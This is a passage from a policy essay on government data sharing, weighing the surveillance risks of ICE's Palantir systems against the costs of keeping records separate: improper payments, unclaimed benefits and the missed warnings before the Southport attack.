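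These systems may also use data from outside the government. ICE plans to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars for data to feed into a Palantir system, according to procurement records described in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026). This weakens the protection of tax secrecy. A judge stopped the tax authority from sending taxpayers' addresses to ICE, but the tax law doesn't cover the same addresses if ICE buys them from a broker.

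In a Maine lawsuit, observers of ICE operations allege that DHS agents drove past their homes to intimidate them and added their names to Investigative Case Management, a Palantir system for investigations. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) relays these claims from a report in Wired. If the allegations are true, DHS has also given this software a new purpose without building a new database, by using a system for investigating crimes to keep files on people who were watching the police.

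The law professor Chinmayi Sharma and a co-author argue that private suppliers have become a third governing power in immigration, alongside the federal government and the states, because they turn policy into code. Their law review article is discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*. In *The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement* (2026), McBrien, Sharma and Patja describe the resulting system as "a code-based Leviathan". This seems to overstate the suppliers' independence, since ICE chose the software, officials set its purposes, and Palantir can't order an arrest. The stronger criticism is that the public can't see how the software turns a broad policy into a list of names. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that basic facts about ELITE's data sources, accuracy and human review remain unknown.

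A supplier outside the government could in principle act as a check by refusing work. Apple and Google, for example, limited what governments could do with contact tracing on their phones. But they didn't depend on health ministries for income, while a contractor that refuses ICE's requests risks losing its business to a competitor.

ICE is also becoming more dependent on Palantir. In October 2026 it cancelled a $5 million to $10 million competition for the system that tracks visa screening and decided to move the system onto Palantir's Foundry platform, as Tang (2026) reports in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*. The published justification gave no price or schedule and didn't explain the choice of Palantir. A 2022 audit found problems in the screening records that remain unresolved and will carry over to the new platform.

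Sharma (2026), in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, objects that nobody can shut down automated enforcement. Congress could cut off the money, and a court could forbid a particular use. But each system added to the same platform makes a complete shutdown harder, because the shutdown would also stop routine work that nobody has challenged. Separate contracts, with a right to export the data in a usable form, would let a court or Congress stop one function without stopping the others.

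## What separation costs

Separate contracts and files make a system easier to stop, but they can also make it worse at its ordinary work. A state whose offices can't consult each other pays benefits to the dead, makes poor people prove the same facts to one office after another, and can miss signs that somebody is about to be hurt. These problems are the best argument for joined systems, and the people who lose most from separation are often those who depend most on the state. The usual reply is that offices could exchange less information, such as a yes-or-no answer, a single authorised match or an aggregate, but this solves only some of the problems.

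### Payments to the wrong people

American agencies estimate that they made $186 billion of improper payments in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Improper Payments* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. About $153 billion of the total was overpayments. An estimated 10.9 percent of spending on food assistance and 14.9 percent of spending on unemployment insurance was improper. Some large programs produce no estimate, so the true total is probably higher.

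Better data could save only part of this money. *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*, by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, notes that the total includes payments that lack paperwork but may turn out to be correct.

The U.S. Treasury runs a matching service called Do Not Pay, which checks payments against lists such as Social Security's death records. The figures for its results measure very different things. The Treasury's *Do Not Pay* page credits the service with helping agencies to "prevent, detect, and recover" $11.7 billion in 2025, but that includes potential fraud and errors as well as money recovered. Miskell (2026) told Congress that matching people who claimed benefits in more than one state identified about $1.3 billion in improper payments.

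The narrowest figure is much smaller. In the 2026 fiscal year the Treasury screened 1.1 billion payments worth $3.7 trillion and returned about 13,500 that would have gone to dead people, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). The returned payments were worth $175 million, or $47 for every million dollars screened. The Treasury said in an earlier update that such payments go back to the agencies for review, so some of the payees may turn out to be alive.

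Scottish figures show a similar gap. According to Audit Scotland's *National fraud exercise saves millions* (2026), matching payrolls, electoral registers and benefit claims has produced outcomes worth £21.7 million since 2024. Public bodies can recover or collect only £6 million of that, and about £9 million is an estimate of future savings and income.

Keeping death records separate from payment checks cost the US government money. For years the Social Security Administration believed that the law barred it from giving the Treasury's Do Not Pay service its full death file, which includes deaths reported by the states. Congress allowed the sharing for three years from December 2023 and has since made it permanent. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) reports that in the first year the full file helped the Treasury prevent, identify or recover an estimated $113.5 million in improper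 payments, at a cost of $4.6 million. These savings required only a narrow exchange, in which the paying agencies send the Treasury a list of names and learn which ones match, without receiving the file.

Agencies attributed $766 billion of overpayments between 2021 and 2024 to problems with data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026). For 73 percent of that amount, the agency could already get the data but didn't use it. Barriers between offices can therefore account for at most 27 percent, or about $209 billion, and that share also includes cases where nobody had the data. The split is rough because agencies classify their own mistakes.

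Critics of the 2025 order on information silos accept part of the case for joining records. *Pitfalls of Trump’s Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy*, by the watchdog group POGO, grants that silos exist and are worth addressing, and that duplicate and inaccurate data is common. It proposes improving the data, replacing old computer systems and tightening the Privacy Act. It also objects that, six months after the order, the government had not shown it prevented any waste or fraud. The Treasury's recent results don't answer this objection, because they come from a different order on payments.

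### Benefits that people never claim

Sharing data can also get money to people who are entitled to it. Belgium's increased reimbursement scheme lowers the cost of health care for poor households. People on social assistance get it automatically because the offices exchange data, and few of them miss out. But Belspo's *TAKE* (2022), the summary of a seven-year research project, estimates that nearly half of all eligible people of working age in its low-income sample did not receive the reimbursement in 2019. About 80 percent of eligible people missed a separate heating allowance. Nearly half of those eligible for the main social assistance benefit did not receive it, and at least two thirds of them were losing €500 a month or more. Frey, writing for the OECD, estimates that 37 to 51 percent of eligible working-age people in Belgium do not receive social assistance.

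People who already receive one benefit may be better at dealing with offices, so comparing them with everyone else could exaggerate the effect of automation. But the researchers also found that the change to fully automatic access considerably reduced the number of people missing out. In a randomised experiment with more than 55,000 low-income households, the weaker measure of contacting people who were probably eligible raised take-up three- to fourfold.

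Granting a benefit automatically requires only a yes-or-no answer. A health insurer needs to know whether a woman receives social assistance, but not how much she gets or why. Finding people who have never claimed anything is harder, because somebody has to search the whole population for low incomes. The tax office could run the search and write to those people itself, so that no other office would see their incomes. The same search could produce a list of people to investigate, so the law has to specify what the list is for.

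Automation also misses some people. *TAKE*, the project's full report (Goedemé, Janssens and colleagues, 2022), calls the reimbursement a derived right, meaning that people qualify for it by receiving another benefit. Anyone who never claims that benefit doesn't get the reimbursement automatically. To automate more benefits, the report recommends a register of wealth and assets. Benefit offices could make narrow queries, but the state would still have to create a very sensitive new file and find a custodian for it.

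### A warning that did not reach the right people

On 29 July 2024 an attacker murdered three young girls in Southport, in north-west England, and harmed many other people. The first report of the Southport Inquiry (2026) examines what schools, police, health services and social workers had known about the attacker. In October 2019 there was information that he intended to use a knife he had been taking to school, but it did not effectively reach the county council until after he carried out an attack at that school in December.

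In March 2022 police found AR on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The inquiry concluded that if the agencies had had even a remotely adequate understanding of his history, the police would have arrested him. They would then probably have searched his home and learned about the ricin seeds he had bought. BASW, the British social workers' association, says the review of the death of Sara Sharif, a child, similarly found that agencies held a great deal of information about her but none had all of it.

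A system of yes-or-no answers would have been a poor remedy, because it warns only people who think to ask. The police also needed details of what AR had done, but they didn't need everyone's school and health records. A duty to warn one named recipient about one named person would have disclosed much less than a shared database.

Some of the failures would have happened even with a shared database. When AR changed schools, the old school sent information about him, but the new one did not open it until after the attack. The council recorded a violent fight between AR and his father in January 2021, but by August its own social workers were no longer taking it into account.

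### Blame and corrections

The inquiry's most important conclusion was about who had been responsible for managing the risk AR posed. Witnesses gave no consistent answer when asked. The police repeatedly considered their role complete once they had referred him to a safeguarding hub, and they did not routinely hear what happened next. Every agency had done something, usually passing the case to somebody else, and the inquiry called the result a "merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments and closed cases.

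The same thing can happen to a benefit claimant. The wage office can say that its figures were correct, and the benefit office can say that it relied on them. Sharing less data between the offices doesn't help, and may make matters worse because each office understands less of the case. The remedy is to name one person who must answer for the decision. US federal payments already work this way. The Treasury sends the money, but an official in the paying agency has to certify the payment and is responsible for its legality. These officials can no longer check every invoice and have to rely on automated systems, according to the Congressional Research Service, but an auditor or a court still knows whom to ask.

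Separate files also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose five offices each keep their own record of a claimant, and each record has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 4.9 percent (1 − 0.99⁵), and she may have to find out which one. With a single shared record the chance is 1 percent, but a mistake affects her at all five offices.

For facts that one office knows best, a narrow exchange can combine the advantages of separation and sharing. As of March 2025, 78 federal agencies and other bodies could check the full death file through Do Not Pay. If SSA wrongly lists a woman as dead, it can correct its file, and all these bodies will get the right answer after the next update. Agencies that keep their own copies have to correct them separately, and decisions already made using the wrong answer also have to be corrected. A custodian should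 therefore log its answers and notify everyone who received a wrong one.

Before an agency cuts somebody's federal benefit because of a computer match, American law requires it to verify the match, tell the person and normally allow 30 days for a reply. This safeguard is useful because matches are often wrong. The Defense Department reported that most of its matches in Do Not Pay were false, sometimes because a supplier's tax number was the same as a dead person's Social Security number.

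### A full income file or one answer

An invented example shows how much a benefit office gains from seeing more data. The office has 100,000 claimants and wants to know who earned too much in March to qualify. In fact, 90,000 earned less than the limit in every month of the year, and 10,000 earned too much in March. Each monthly wage record has a 1 percent chance of putting a person on the wrong side of the limit, independently of the others.

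If the wage office answers only yes or no about March, it wrongly flags 900 of the 90,000 eligible people (1 percent) and correctly flags 9,900 ineligible people, so one flag in twelve is wrong. If the benefit office gets the full file and applies the same rule, the result is the same because the records contain the same errors.

The full file can reduce or increase the number of people wrongly flagged, depending on how the office uses it. Officials could compare a suspicious March figure with the other eleven months. Suppose this clears half of those wrongly flagged. But the office could also flag anyone who appears to exceed the limit in any month. An eligible person would then have a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged in each of twelve months, or 11.4 percent over the year (1 − 0.99¹²).

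| What the benefit office receives and does | Eligible people wrongly flagged | Monthly wages it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full file, flags any month over the limit | 10,225 | 1,200,000 |
| Full file, checks March only | 900 | 1,200,000 |
| Full file, checks March, then compares other months | 450 | 1,200,000 |
| Yes-or-no answer about March | 900 | None |
| Yes-or-no answer, then full records of those flagged | 450 | 129,600 |

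The last option does as well as the best use of the full file, and the office sees about a ninth as many wages. It needs a cap on the number of questions, since asking about all twelve months would produce the same 10,225 false flags as the first option. With only an aggregate, the office would learn just that 10,800 claimants appear to be over the limit, which might help it decide whether a check is worthwhile.

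A bare answer also hides mistakes in the rule. If the wage office calculated March earnings by averaging income over the year, as Robodebt did, the benefit office would see only a "yes" and could not detect the fault. Anyone who disputes an answer therefore needs to see the figures and the calculation behind it.

### Power in the middle

Narrow exchanges reduce what offices learn about people, but they can give whoever runs the exchange much power. Do Not Pay was available to about 4 percent of federal programs in 2025 and 99 percent a year later. It does not stop payments by itself, though an agency can apparently arrange for certain matches to stop them automatically. The director of the White House budget office can designate more databases for it. A person listed in a new database could then have trouble with many programs at once, even if no one at those programs had seen it.

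In Britain, the equivalent matching exercise is moving from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Work and Pensions, according to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative* page. A contractor runs the matching service, and the authority says the legal powers and data handling will not change. But a department that decides on and pays benefits will now also be in charge of the body that matches other public bodies' records. Computing a match without pooling the files would limit what the operator sees, but the operator could still choose which lists to match. An exchange is safer with a body that neither pays benefits nor investigates claimants.

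Strict rules on public records can also push offices towards private firms. States use 34 data sources, some of them commercial, to check income or assets for six federally funded programs. Some federal agencies buy data that another agency already has, because that agency can't provide the service they need. In its 2024 budget request, the Treasury asked Congress to let Do Not Pay use data from credit reporting agencies on people's income and residence. Quick answers from public custodians would remove some of the reasons to buy data, but offices could still buy it, so limits on sharing public records also need to cover purchases of the same facts.

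### Fraud without a known question

Yes-or-no answers and authorised matches work when an office knows what to ask, but fraud investigators often don't. Suppose a gang files 300 claims with several agencies, using different names, addresses and employers, and has the money paid into four bank accounts. Each claim looks ordinary. Asking whether each claimant's income is below the limit would return "yes" 300 times, and matching names would find nothing. The gang's claims wouldn't stand out in aggregate figures that also cover thousands of honest claimants. To find the gang, an investigator has to search full records from several agencies for connections that nobody specified in advance.

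GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* (2026) puts the government's losses to fraud at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, although nobody knows how much of this an open-ended search would find. Once investigators discover a pattern, they can often turn it into a narrow check. For instance, the Treasury now checks who owns the bank accounts that receive federal payments, which doesn't require every benefit office to see everyone's bank records.

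Only a small group of investigators therefore needs to search freely. They could work on a temporary copy with coded identities and ask an independent body for permission before learning a name. SyRI used coded identities and had a deletion deadline, but it lacked independent approval and its model was secret. Even a better version would put the records of many innocent people in one place during the search. Sharing less data can't prevent that without making the search ineffective, so the protection has to come from whoever authorises the search and from a deadline for destroying the copy.
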